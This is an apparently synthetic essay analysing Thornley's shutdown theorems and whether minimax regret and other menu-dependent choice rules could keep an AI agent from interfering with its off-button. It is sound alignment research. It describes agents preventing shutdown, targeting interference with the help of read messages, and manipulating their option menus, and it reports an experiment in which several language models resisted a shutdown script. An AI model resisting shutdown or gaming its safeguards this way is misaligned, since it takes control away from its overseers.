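# Minimax regret and other menu-dependent choice rules as ways around the shutdown theorems

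## The shutdown theorems and their assumption that menus do not matter

The shutdown problem is to design a useful artificial agent that people can reliably switch off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) divides it into three requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause button presses, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. An agent that does nothing would leave the button alone, so the difficulty is designing one that behaves well around the button and is also useful.

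The shutdown problem does not arise for every system. Thornley, a philosopher, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not know that people could shut it down and could not stop them if it did. But an agent that understands its situation and can act in the wider world might disable its off-switch, copy itself to new servers or talk people out of shutting it down. Many goals would give it a reason to, because it can achieve little once it is off. An agent that always did what people wanted would not pose this problem, but Thornley doubts that developers can count on building one. He looks instead for preferences that would keep an imperfectly aligned agent from interfering with its off-switch.

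Three theorems each show that an agent whose preferences meet some mild-looking conditions has an incentive to interfere with its shutdown button. So an agent that can be trusted to leave the button alone must break at least one of the conditions. One of them concerns the menu, which is the set of options open to the agent at a given choice (Thornley's term is "option set"). It requires that the agent's preference between two options be the same whatever else is on the menu. A choice rule is menu-dependent if its ranking of two options can change when a third option is added or removed. Decision theorists have studied several such rules, of which minimax regret is probably the best known, but few authors have asked what an agent following one would do about its own shutdown button.

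### The choice about the button

Thornley models an agent that acts in discrete timesteps. A trajectory is a full sequence of situations and actions, or one possible life of the agent. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, with probabilities given by the agent's beliefs. The basic relation between lotteries is weak preference, roughly "at least as good as". The agent prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X. It is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a preferential gap between them if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

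An agent lacks a preference both when it is indifferent and when it has a preferential gap, but you can distinguish the two by slightly improving one option. Someone indifferent between two envelopes with three dollars in each will prefer whichever envelope gains a dollar. Someone who cannot rank a career as an accountant against a career as a clown will probably still be unable to rank them if one salary rises by a dollar. Both examples come from a companion essay with the same main title, Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*.

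The theorems' central case is what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, where the agent chooses between three actions that differ only in how likely the button is to be pressed. If the agent chooses Leave, it leaves the button under people's full control and expects a press with probability g. If it chooses Prevent, it tries to stop a press, and the probability falls to f. If it chooses Cause, it tries to bring about a press, and the probability rises to h. So 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1.

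After the action, either the button is pressed and the agent shuts down at once, or the button stays unpressed and the agent carries on. The action has no other effect. In particular, Prevent and Cause use no resources and do not change what the agent can expect once the button's status is settled. P(Leave) is the lottery the agent expects if it chooses Leave and the button is pressed, and U(Leave) is the lottery it expects if it chooses Leave and the button stays unpressed. The same notation applies to Prevent and Cause. Thornley calls an agent shutdown-averse if it would reliably choose Prevent, and shutdown-seeking if it would reliably choose Cause.

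### The First Theorem

The First Theorem has six conditions.

- Option Set Independence: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y on some menu, it weakly prefers X to Y on every menu.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose, or get without choosing, at the next timestep after each available action, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in the actions it chose in shutdown-influencing states.
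- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: the agent stays indifferent when probability moves between parts of a lottery that it is indifferent between. If it is indifferent between X and Y, for instance, it is also indifferent between 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z and 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Better Chances: for any probabilities p > q, the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y.

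Two of these are weaker than their names suggest. Backward Induction requires only that the agent think one step ahead. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation allows the agent to care a great deal about whether the button ends up pressed, but not about whether it tried to influence the button.

Given all six, an agent that prefers some unpressed lottery U to the corresponding pressed lottery P reliably chooses Prevent in a shutdown-influencing state, and an agent with the opposite preference reliably chooses Cause. The proof for Prevent follows.

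1. The lotteries P(Prevent), P(Leave) and P(Cause) are identical except for the action the agent took beforehand. By Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, the agent is indifferent between their matching trajectories, and by Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries it is then indifferent between the lotteries themselves. The same holds for the three U lotteries.
2. Suppose the agent prefers U(Prevent) to P(Prevent). It is indifferent between U(Leave) and U(Prevent), and between P(Prevent) and P(Leave). Transitivity joins the three links, so the agent prefers U(Leave) to P(Leave).
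3. Since f is smaller than g, Better Chances now applies. The agent prefers f·P(Leave) + (1 − f)·U(Leave) to g·P(Leave) + (1 − g)·U(Leave), because the former puts more weight on the outcome it likes.
4. By step 1 and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, the agent is indifferent between f·P(Leave) + (1 − f)·U(Leave) and f·P(Prevent) + (1 − f)·U(Prevent). Transitivity, used a second time, gives a preference for f·P(Prevent) + (1 − f)·U(Prevent) over g·P(Leave) + (1 − g)·U(Leave). Parallel reasoning puts it above h·P(Cause) + (1 − h)·U(Cause) too.
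5. By Backward Induction these three lotteries are what the agent takes Prevent, Leave and Cause to give. It therefore prefers Prevent to both alternatives. Thornley assumes that an agent reliably avoids any action it strictly disprefers to another available one, so it reliably chooses Prevent.

The argument for Cause is the mirror image, with h > g doing the work in step 3.

Thornley invokes Option Set Independence only once, before the numbered steps, so that he can speak of a preference between two lotteries without naming a menu. But the proof relies on it to apply preferences from other menus to the agent's actual choice in the shutdown-influencing state, where the options are Prevent, Leave and Cause. The proof begins from a preference between U and P, and the agent never chooses between those two in that state. Step 3 then compares the Leave lottery with a hypothetical lottery in which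 the agent chooses Leave but faces Prevent's press probability, and that lottery is not on the menu either.

A menu-dependent agent could accept every pairwise verdict and still rank Prevent, Leave and Cause differently when all three are available. But dropping the condition allows this without guaranteeing it. The agent will leave the button alone only if its ranking of the three options differs from the pairwise one in favour of Leave.

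### Usefulness and patience

The First Theorem poses no problem for an agent that lacks a preference between being shut down and carrying on. The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent can only rarely lack that preference. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, the condition that the agent has no preferential gaps. If such an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, it prefers an option to X exactly when it prefers that option to Y, and it disprefers an option to X exactly when it disprefers that option to Y.

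Completeness rules out a preferential gap, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y. If it prefers some X⁺ to X, then by Transitivity it also prefers X⁺ to Y. The other cases are proved the same way. The proof again relies on Option Set Independence, because the comparisons of X⁺ with X, X with Y, and X⁺ with Y belong to three different menus, and the proof treats them as parts of one ranking.

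Thornley illustrates the result with an agent whose job is to discover facts. To be useful, it must generally prefer more facts to fewer among trajectories of the same length. Suppose that short trajectories, which end in early shutdown, and long trajectories can each have 0 to 5 facts, and that within each length the agent always prefers the higher number. That makes 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. If the agent is indifferent between a short trajectory with 3 facts and a long one with 2, it must prefer a long one with 3 to that short trajectory, and that short trajectory to a long one with 1. So each short trajectory can tie with at most one long trajectory, and vice versa, which means the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the remaining 30 or more it has a preference, and by the First Theorem that preference leads it to choose Prevent or Cause when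 such a pair is at stake. Thornley grants that the example is too neat, since a real agent could be useful with a messier pattern of preferences, but many preferences within each length will still produce many preferences across lengths.

Thornley's own preferred escape is to train agents with incomplete preferences, so that they have a preferential gap between lives of different lengths.

The Third Theorem addresses the objection that an agent might leave a button alone because interfering with it usually takes time, energy or computing power. In the shutdown-influencing state, interfering is assumed to require none of these. Thornley's answer depends on the agent's patience, meaning its willingness to accept less now for more later. The theorem's conditions are Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness and Pareto Indifference. Pareto Indifference makes the agent indifferent between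 trajectories with the same time of shutdown and the same utility at every timestep, where utility measures how far the agent achieves its goals at that timestep.

Let utility be the number of facts discovered. A fact-finding agent with a modest amount of patience will prefer to discover 0 facts at the first timestep and 101 at the second over 50 at the first and 0 at the second. This holds whatever comes afterwards, including shutdown at the third timestep. Suppose it is also indifferent between a last timestep in which it discovers nothing and being shut down one timestep sooner. Then:

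- it prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, 0, shutdown);
- it is indifferent between (50, 0, shutdown) and (50, shutdown);
- by Transitivity, it ranks (0, 101, shutdown) above (50, shutdown).

So this agent would give up 50 early discoveries to avoid being switched off at the second timestep. It would put the resources it needed for those discoveries into preventing the shutdown instead.

The general form of the theorem also covers shutdown-seeking. Take an agent that would give up some utility e early for a larger gain later, and would refuse an extra e early if it meant a larger loss later. By Completeness, the agent prefers shutdown at the later timestep, prefers carrying on, or is indifferent between them. In each case, Transitivity implies that it either sacrifices e to avoid that shutdown or forgoes an extra e to obtain it. The more patient the agent, the larger e can be for a given later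 gain or loss. Since patience is part of usefulness, Thornley concludes that people cannot rely on utility losses alone to protect the button, unless they can ensure that the agent always loses more by interfering than it is willing to give up.

### A rule for which menus matter

All three theorems assume Option Set Independence, so, at least on paper, none of them applies to an agent that violates it. Minimax regret is one rule that violates it. The rule is defined using states of the world, meaning ways the world might be for all the agent knows. (A shutdown-influencing state, by contrast, is a situation the agent is in at a particular time.) The regret of an option in a given state is the value of the best option on the menu in that state minus the value of the option chosen. An agent following minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret across states is smallest.

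In an invented example, a stallholder at an outdoor fair has to decide what to sell before knowing whether it will rain. The first two columns of figures are profits.

| | Rain | Sun | Largest regret if only tea and sandwiches are on the menu | Largest regret if all three are on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 8 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Sandwiches | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 14 | – | 8 |

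When the menu has only tea and sandwiches, tea earns 3 less than sandwiches in sun, and sandwiches earn 4 less than tea in rain. Tea's largest regret is therefore 3 and sandwiches' is 4, so the stallholder sells tea. Then a supplier offers ice cream, which raises the best possible profit in sun from 10 to 14 and tea's largest regret to 7. Sandwiches now fall 4 short of the best option in both sun and rain, and ice cream falls 8 short in rain. The stallholder switches to sandwiches, even though the profits from tea and sandwiches have not changed. Ice cream is a decoy, an option that the agent does not choose but whose presence changes which other option it chooses.

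Minimax regret gives every option on a menu a single number, so its ranking within that menu is complete and transitive. It violates Option Set Independence only because its ranking of two options can change when the rest of the menu changes.

The stallholder in this example uses no probabilities. An agent with a single prior, meaning one probability distribution over the states, can rank the options by average profit, and that ranking does not depend on the menu. If rain and sun are equally likely, the average profit is 7.5 for tea and 7 for each of the others, so tea beats sandwiches whether or not ice cream is available. Averaging regrets gives the same ranking, because an option's average regret is the average of the best available profits, which is the same for every option on the menu, minus that option's own average profit. The menu dependence therefore comes from using the largest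 regret instead of the average. This matters for the button because the agent in Thornley's setting already has definite probabilities f, g and h of a press, so it is not obvious that regret can make any difference there.

### Thornley's two questions

For each condition in the theorems, Thornley asks whether developers could feasibly train a useful agent to violate it, and whether violating it would help to keep the agent shutdownable. Thornley finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes, but describes this look at the conditions as cursory.

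Some of the conditions are poor candidates for an agent to violate. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one timestep ahead, and it is hard to see how it could be useful. Better Chances looks like a precondition of minimally sensible action under uncertainty. The most natural condition to give up is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, by training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that we could be confident this training had worked. An agent punished in training for blocking access to the button may learn to dislike only that, and remain willing to mislead or threaten people, enlist other agents or build successors that do not respond to the button. Even a general dislike of interference might be too weak when the agent has an unusually good opportunity, and the Third Theorem suggests that patient agents will sometimes sacrifice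 a great deal to interfere.

Thornley says only that developers could perhaps train useful agents to violate Transitivity, but that, given its role in the First Theorem, it is hard to see how this would keep them shutdownable. The proof partly supports this. Steps 2 and 4 use Transitivity to carry a preference across lotteries that differ only in whether the agent tried to interfere. The theorem would not apply to an agent whose preferences failed to carry across, but that failure would give the agent no particular reason to choose Leave. Thornley's remark concerns only this proof and does not settle what an agent with a specific kind of intransitive preference would do.

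Thornley is slightly more encouraging about violating Option Set Independence. One way to do so is Stuart Armstrong's 2015 proposal to give the agent a utility function with a correcting term that varies to keep the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Thornley thinks this approach shows some promise, but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways in which such agents fail to be shutdownable. The discussion does not cover regret or any other menu-dependent rule, so both of Thornley's questions are still open for most of these rules.

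### Thorstad's objection

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) argues that the First Theorem describes the wrong situation. It distinguishes conditional from unconditional preferences with the example of a dog that has picked something up on a walk. The dog unconditionally prefers to eat it, but prefers to drop it conditional on being told to. Thorstad thinks the theorem captures only unconditional preferences, because nobody in a shutdown-influencing state has yet asked the agent to shut down.

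Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step at which people may or may not request shutdown, and argues that a request changes both the agent's beliefs and the trajectories. If people want the agent off, that is a credible sign that carrying on may lead to disaster, so many agents will expect to do better by being off. An agent that cares about human preferences may be indifferent between Prevent and Cause when nobody has requested shutdown, yet object to Prevent when it follows a request. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation even though nobody trained it to have strong preferences about the button.

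Thorstad connects this with an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's prompt also told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. The results for o3 and GPT-5 fit Thorstad's distinction, while Grok 4's result shows that a plain request does not always work, though the experiment used a single low-stakes task.

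Thornley could reply to both points. The First Theorem applies both before and after a request, using whatever beliefs the agent has at the time. If the agent still prefers to carry on, it chooses Prevent. If the request has convinced it that being off is better, it chooses Cause, which Thornley also counts as interference. (Thorstad deliberately drops that part of the problem, seeing no harm in an agent that encourages its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.) How far a request shifts the agent's preference also depends on its goals. A fact-finding agent that hears a request to stop learns that people object to what it is doing, but not that it would discover fewer facts by carrying on. Thornley's doubts about trained aversions apply to the agent that objects to Prevent after a request, because developers would need to know that its respect for requests was general and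 strong enough.

Thorstad anticipates some of this and answers that it brings in a new premise. An agent may fail to do everything people want, Thorstad argues, without being so unconcerned with them that it would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and Thornley's argument does not establish that agents will be that unconcerned. This reply seems right against the use of the theorem as evidence of existential risk, which is Thorstad's target, but it has less force against the theorem as a guide to design. Thornley wants preferences that would keep an agent from interfering with the button even if its concern for people were defective, and an agent that behaves well because it respects requests does not meet that need.

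The dispute does not extend to the condition about menus. Thorstad restates it as "Menu-Independence" and lists it with Transitivity and Backward Induction among the familiar assumptions. Citing a 1993 paper by the economist Amartya Sen, Thorstad notes that some authors reject the condition, but declines to challenge it.

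## Minimax regret when the agent does not know whether the button will be pressed

Minimax regret comes from statistics. Around 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed that when nobody can put probabilities on the possible states of the world, one should choose the action with the least bad worst outcome. Decision theorists now usually call this rule maximin. Leonard Savage applied the rule to regrets instead of outcomes. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) calls regret "loss" because he thought "regret" was too emotional a word.

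Savage objected that Wald's maximin rule can make evidence worthless. Consider a person deciding whether to use a ladder that may be defective or replace it. Replacing it has a payoff of -1 either way, while using it has a payoff of -10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. Someone who follows maximin replaces the ladder however many fallible tests suggest it is sound, because it might still be defective. A good test can persuade someone who minimises maximum regret to use the ladder, because they also count the regret of replacing a sound one.

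Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, favours minimax regret for choosing between treatments on the basis of trial data, partly because it treats all the states in a more balanced way than maximin does. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe how Britain's National Grid uses the rule, under the name "least worst regret", to decide each year which reinforcements of the electricity network to start. They also compared minimax regret with maximin on random problems with two equally likely states and three options, drawing the costs from between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under maximin.

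Savage thought of minimax regret as a rule of thumb. The rule gives a state full weight however improbable it seems. One of his examples is an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it have the same largest regret, so the rule ranks the two options equally, although almost anyone would have bet against obsolescence.

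The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 to the menu dependence of minimax regret. Savage illustrates the objection with a customer who was going to buy chicken, hears that the butcher also has geese, and therefore asks for duck. He agrees that this would be absurd if the rule were supposed to identify the best option, but replies that he knows of nobody who claims it does. He also points out that this is less strange in a group, since a committee that was about to agree on chicken might well settle on duck once some members learn that they could have goose.

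*Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951) examined which axioms lead to each of several criteria for choosing without probabilities, and the economists Takashi Hayashi and Jörg Stoye later derived regret rules from axioms. Their axioms determine which additions to a menu can change what the agent does about its button.

### Regret with a single prior

As the stallholder's average profits showed, regret makes no difference to an agent with a single prior. To put this generally, let u(a, s) be the value of option a in state s, let best(s) be the highest value that any option on the menu has in state s, and let p(s) be the probability of s. The expected regret of a is

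Σ p(s) [best(s) − u(a, s)] = Σ p(s) best(s) − Σ p(s) u(a, s).

The second sum on the right is the expected utility of a, and the first does not depend on a, so the option with the lowest expected regret is the one with the highest expected utility. A decoy can change only the first sum, so it does not affect the order of the other options.

This covers Thornley's shutdown-influencing state. Suppose running is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown 0, and the button is pressed with probability f under Prevent, g under Leave and h under Cause. The expected utilities are then 10(1 − f), 10(1 − g) and 10(1 − h). Since f < g < h, Prevent has the highest expected utility and therefore the lowest expected regret. For example, if the probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the expected utilities are 9, 5 and 1.

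An agent that averages its unadjusted regrets therefore behaves exactly as the First Theorem predicts, though one that magnifies large regrets before averaging can behave differently. Minimax regret can make a difference only if the agent lacks the definite probabilities that Thornley gives it.

### The button without probabilities

Suppose the agent has no view about how likely people are to press the button. In one state they press it, and in the other they do not. Running is again worth 10 and shutdown 0. Prevent always works but lowers the outcome's value by c, which lies between 0 and 10. Cause also always works. The agent must pick one option without randomizing, although Savage also allowed random choices, which would let it hedge. The figures for the button here are illustrative calculations from the definitions of the rules.

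| | People will press | People will not press | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10 − c | 10 − c | c |
| Leave | 0 | 10 | 10 − c |
| Cause | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the agent chooses Prevent and people would not have pressed the button, its regret is c. If it chooses Leave and people press, its regret is the 10 − c it could have kept. An agent that minimizes its maximum regret therefore chooses Prevent when c is below 5 and Leave when c is above 5.

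An agent that maximises expected utility assigns probability g to a press if it leaves the button alone. Its expected utility is 10 − c from Prevent and 10(1 − g) from Leave, so it prevents when c is below 10g. A maximin agent compares the worst cases, 10 − c and 0, and prevents when c is below 10.

On this menu, the minimax regret agent acts as if a press were as likely as not. It interferes less than a maximin agent, and less than an expected-utility agent that thinks people will probably switch it off. But people rarely use most off-switches. If the chance of a press is one in twenty, the expected-utility agent will give up at most 0.5 to prevent it, while the minimax regret agent will give up almost 5. Savage found the same fault in the bet on car engines, and here it makes the agent more willing to interfere.

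Evidence can also make the agent interfere again. Let c be 6, so that the agent chooses Leave. Now suppose it can read its operators' messages without reducing its payoff, and that the messages correctly indicate whether people will press the button nine times out of ten, whether or not they will. It could plan to prevent if the messages indicate a press and to leave the button alone otherwise. This plan's expected payoff is 3.6 if people will press and 9.4 if they will not. Its largest regret is 0.6, compared with 4 for Leave and 6 for Prevent, so the agent adopts the plan and blocks nine in ten of the presses that people intend. Savage wanted a rule that lets evidence affect choices, but an agent that uses evidence well will direct its interference at the occasions when people want to shut it down.

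In Thornley's shutdown-influencing state, interfering is free, so c is 0 and Prevent is worth 10 whether or not people will press. Whatever else is on the menu, Prevent is as good as Leave if people will not press and better if they will. Adding a decoy can at most make the two tie under minimax regret. For example, if the agent could also choose an option worth −15 if people press and 30 if they do not, Prevent and Leave would both have a largest regret of 20. Manski notes that minimax regret allows such ties when an option is worse only in states that do not give its largest regret. Savage breaks them by ruling out any option that another option at least matches in every state and beats in at least one, which here rules out Leave.

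### Two decoys

When interfering reduces the agent's payoff, adding an option that the agent never takes can change whether it interferes. Suppose c is 2, so that the agent chooses Prevent, and a risky project then becomes available. The project is worth 20 if people leave the agent running, but −10 if they press the button halfway through, because it leaves a mess.

| | People will press | People will not press | Largest regret without the project | Largest regret with the project |
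|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 8 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Leave | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Cause | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Risky project | −10 | 20 | – | 18 |

In the state where people do not press the button, the project raises the best possible result from 10 to 20. Prevent and Leave now both have high regret in that state, and Prevent's regret is 2 higher because choosing it lowers the result by 2. The agent therefore switches to Leave and does not take up the project.

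The opposite can happen too. Let c be 6, so that the agent chooses Leave, and add an emergency escape. The escape is worth 10 if people were going to press the button, because it preserves everything the agent would have achieved, and −10 if they were not, because it wrecks the agent's work without any benefit.

| | People will press | People will not press | Largest regret without the escape | Largest regret with the escape |
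|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Cause | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Emergency escape | 10 | −10 | – | 20 |

The agent now chooses Prevent rather than the escape. Without the escape, the most it could have saved if the button was pressed was 4. With the escape available, it could have saved 10, so doing nothing carries more regret. Adding a drastic form of interference as a decoy therefore pushes the agent towards a milder form. This is a problem for using menu dependence as a safeguard, because a capable agent in the open world will often have drastic options.

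An expected-utility agent with a fixed g does not react in this way. With c at 2, it prefers Prevent to Leave if g is above 0.2 and the reverse if g is below 0.2, with or without the risky project. It could make both of the minimax regret agent's choices only if g were exactly 0.2, which would make it indifferent between Prevent and Leave.

Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give a similar example with a delivery robot. The robot has fallen down some stairs with a thousand cupcakes and doesn't know whether it has broken one, which the client will accept, or ten, which the client will not. It can carry on, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container and check, at some loss. Of these options, checking minimises its largest regret. When they add a decoy, a gamble with twice the gains and losses of carrying on, the robot carries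 on without checking.

The decoy that protects the button has another weakness. Leave can never beat Prevent by more than c, the utility the agent loses by interfering, because that is the only difference between them when people do not press. If c is small, Leave wins by only a small margin, and a slight error in the agent's estimates could reverse the choice.

The other weakness is that the agent may be able to combine options. The risky project is bad in one state only because a press would interrupt it. An agent that loses 2 by blocking the button and then starts the project gets 18 in both states, so its largest regret is 2. The agent chooses this combination if it is available, so the project that was supposed to keep it away from the button gives it a better reason to interfere. The decoy works only if the agent cannot both block the button and pursue the project.

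### Which options can act as decoys

The two reversals are instances of a general result. Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is the only best one in some state, somebody can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitable option to the menu. This is a way to prove it:

1. Let a be the only best option in state k, and let K be a number larger than any regret that any option now has in any state.
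2. Add a decoy that beats a by K in state k and is so bad in every other state that its regret there is more than K.
3. In the other states the best available value has not changed, so the regrets of the original options stay below K.
4. In state k, a has a regret of exactly K. Every other original option was worse than a in that state, so its regret is more than K.
5. So a has the smallest largest regret, and the agent chooses it.

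(Anderson and Zachary use a smaller decoy, which can leave a tie. With c at 2, theirs would be worth 0 if people press and 18 if they do not, and it would tie with Leave at 8.)

For any c between 0 and 10, Prevent is the single best option if people will press the button, and Leave is the single best option if they will not. So some decoy makes the agent choose Leave, and another makes it choose Prevent. Cause is not the single best option in either state, and no decoy can make this agent prefer it to Leave.

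Anderson and Zachary worry about how people could use this result. A firm bidding for a contract could submit an artificial proposal just to make its real one look better. An agent that can alter its own menu could do something similar with its button.

A developer who wants to protect the button with a decoy has to offer the agent something that really would be better than all its other options in some state. In Halpern and Leung's version of Stoye's axioms, an option is never strictly optimal relative to a menu if, in every state, something on the menu is at least as good, though not necessarily the same thing each time. One axiom requires that adding such options leave the agent's ranking of the others unchanged. Minimax regret satisfies it because regret depends on the other options only through the best value in each state. With c at 2, an added option can affect the choice between Prevent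 and Leave only if it is worth more than 8 when people will press or more than 10 when they will not.

Another axiom requires the agent to rank two options the same way on every menu if neither option's value depends on the state. The remaining axioms are more familiar and include completeness, transitivity, and a requirement that the agent not rank one option below another that is no better in any state. Together with a further condition called Symmetry, the axioms single out minimax regret. However, Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the ranges of payoffs in different states overlap, and that a similar condition applies to minimax regret. The ranges overlap in the button example because Prevent is worth the same in both states.

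Human shoppers respond to a different kind of decoy. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) describes an experiment in which 36% of 106 people chose a Cross pen over six dollars in cash. When 115 other people were also offered an unattractive second pen, 46% chose the Cross pen and 2% chose the unattractive one. The second pen was worse than the Cross pen in every way, so adding it could not have changed the choice of anyone who was minimising regret.

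Gulko and Leung propose a rule that does respond to such decoys. An agent following maximin safety measures how far each option is above the worst one on the menu in each state, then chooses the option whose smallest margin is largest. In the button case with c at 2, the agent's choice depends on whether Cause is on the menu. If the menu contains only Prevent and Leave, each is the worst option in one state, so both have a smallest margin of 0 and they tie. If Cause is added, Prevent is at least 8 above the worst option in both states, while Leave is still joint worst if people press, so the agent chooses Prevent. A developer could reverse this by adding a foolish option worth −10 if people press and 0 if they do not. Leave would then have a smallest margin of 10 and Prevent one of 8. Foolish options are easier to supply than brilliant ones, but an agent in the real world already has many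 of them, and nobody chose them for their effect on what it does about the button.

### Regret rules without menu dependence

Anderson and Zachary prove that, within a broad family of rules, no version of regret both ignores decoys and differs from expected utility. They consider an agent that has at least three options, combines each option's regrets into a single score, and chooses the option with the lowest score. The score must vary continuously with the regrets and never fall when a regret rises. If changes to a third option never affect the agent's ranking of the other two, the agent is maximising expected utility for some assignment of probabilities.

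Making a third option better in one state can add the same amount to the other two options' regrets in that state. If this must not change how those two rank, then adding the same amounts to two lists of regrets must never change which has the lower score. Anderson and Zachary apply this step to every state and show that lists of regrets with equal scores form flat, parallel surfaces. The score therefore ranks options by a weighted sum of their regrets. Because the score never falls as a regret rises, the weights are not negative and can be rescaled to serve as probabilities. By the single-prior equivalence, minimising that sum is the same as maximising expected utility. Savage had noticed the connection in general terms, writing that a method of choice free of Chernoff's problem amounts to a simple ranking of actions, and that such a ranking, if it also respects his other principles, practically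 defines a set of personal probabilities.

Most agents will fall somewhere between having a single prior and being completely ignorant. Halpern and Leung describe a rule for these cases. The agent has a set of probability distributions, calculates each option's expected regret under each of them, and chooses the option whose highest expected regret is lowest. This rule is equivalent to maximising expected utility when the set contains only one distribution, and to minimax regret when it contains all of them.

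Suppose the agent is sure only that the probability g of a press, if it leaves the button alone, is between 0.1 and 0.3. Prevent's expected regret is (1 − g)c, which is highest when g is 0.1. Leave's is g(10 − c), which is highest when g is 0.3. On the original menu, the agent prevents when Prevent's maximum, 0.9c, is less than Leave's, 0.3(10 − c), which happens when c is below 2.5.

Decoys can still move this threshold, but only between 1 and 3. If c is below 1, Prevent has a higher expected utility than Leave for every g between 0.1 and 0.3. Prevent therefore has a lower expected regret for every such g on any menu, and so a lower maximum expected regret. If c is above 3, Leave has the lower maximum by the same reasoning. When c is between 1 and 3, Prevent has the higher expected utility for some of these values of g and Leave for others, so a decoy can change which has the lower maximum.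 For example, when c is 2, adding a project worth −100 if people press the button and 20 if they do not moves the agent from Prevent to Leave, because Leave's maximum expected regret is then 9.8 and Prevent's is 10.8.

Decoys have more effect the less the agent knows about its operators, and a competent agent will try to learn more. In Halpern and Leung's approach, the agent assigns each distribution a weight and updates it according to how well that distribution predicted what the agent has seen. If the observations come from a stable process, the weights almost surely concentrate on the true distribution, and the agent eventually behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. An agent that watches people use the button in a regular way would therefore gradually lose its menu dependence and any protection a decoy had given.

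### The Second Theorem inside one menu

A minimax regret agent's ranking within any one menu is complete and transitive, so the Second Theorem may still apply to the agent, even though the theorem relies on Option Set Independence, which minimax regret can violate.

Some authors still call the rule intransitive, because they compare choices from different menus. Take three options, A, B and C, whose values in three states are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). When offered two at a time, a minimax regret agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle. When all three are on the menu, each has a largest regret of 2, so the agent is indifferent.

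Galeazzi and Marti (2023), in *Choice Structures in Games*, conclude that no single preference order can describe such an agent. In one of their examples, a player is indifferent between three of her four possible moves, but when one of those three becomes unavailable, she is no longer indifferent between the other two. They describe her with a choice function, which lists the acceptable options for each menu separately. A choice function is the right tool for comparing menus, but an agent deciding about its button faces one menu at a time.

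A version of the Second Theorem therefore holds for each menu. Suppose the agent lacks a preference between X and Y on menu M. If it prefers another option on M to X, it also prefers that option to Y, and if it disprefers the option to X, it also disprefers it to Y. This follows because lacking a preference means that X and Y have the same largest regret, so comparing an option's largest regret with X's gives the same result as comparing it with Y's. The proof compares only options on M, so it does not need Option Set Independence.

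At c = 5, for example, the agent is indifferent between Prevent and Leave. Suppose the agent then finds another way to block the button, with c = 4.9, and adds it to the menu. The new method has a maximum regret of 4.9, compared with 5 for the original Prevent and 5.1 for Leave, so this small improvement is enough to make the agent block the button.

If the options of Thornley's fact-finding agent are particular trajectories, with no uncertainty about what each one yields, the regret of a trajectory is the value of the best one on the menu minus its own value. The agent therefore ranks trajectories by value. This ranking is the same on every menu, as the axiom about options with constant value requires, so Thornley's limit of 6 ties among the 36 mixed pairs still applies.

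A minimax regret agent has just as many preferences between shutting down and continuing to run as an expected-utility agent with the same values. A decoy can affect whether the agent acts on such a preference when it is unsure whether people will press the button, but it cannot create the preferential gaps that Thornley's proposal depends on.

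## Minimax regret when it is uncertain whether shutdown is good

So far the agent has been sure that running is better for its goals than shutdown, and unsure only whether people would press the button. It might instead be unsure whether running is better. Suppose an agent controls the cooling in a seed bank, and pressing its button returns control of the freezers to the staff. If the agent's model of the freezers is accurate, running is better than shutdown by an amount a. If the model is faulty, the agent is slowly ruining the seeds, and running is worse than shutdown by an amount b. The agent has no single prior over these two hypotheses. The example is invented, and the regret figures below are illustrative calculations from the definitions of the rules.

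### Two hypotheses and a set of priors

In Thornley's framework, each action gives the agent a single lottery. The seed-bank agent does not fit because, although it has definite probabilities f, g and h of a press, Leave gives it one lottery if its model is sound and another if the model is faulty, and it has no settled way of combining the two. The First Theorem as stated does not apply to such an agent, but you can restate the theorem's conditions for options of this kind and see which conditions the agent breaks.

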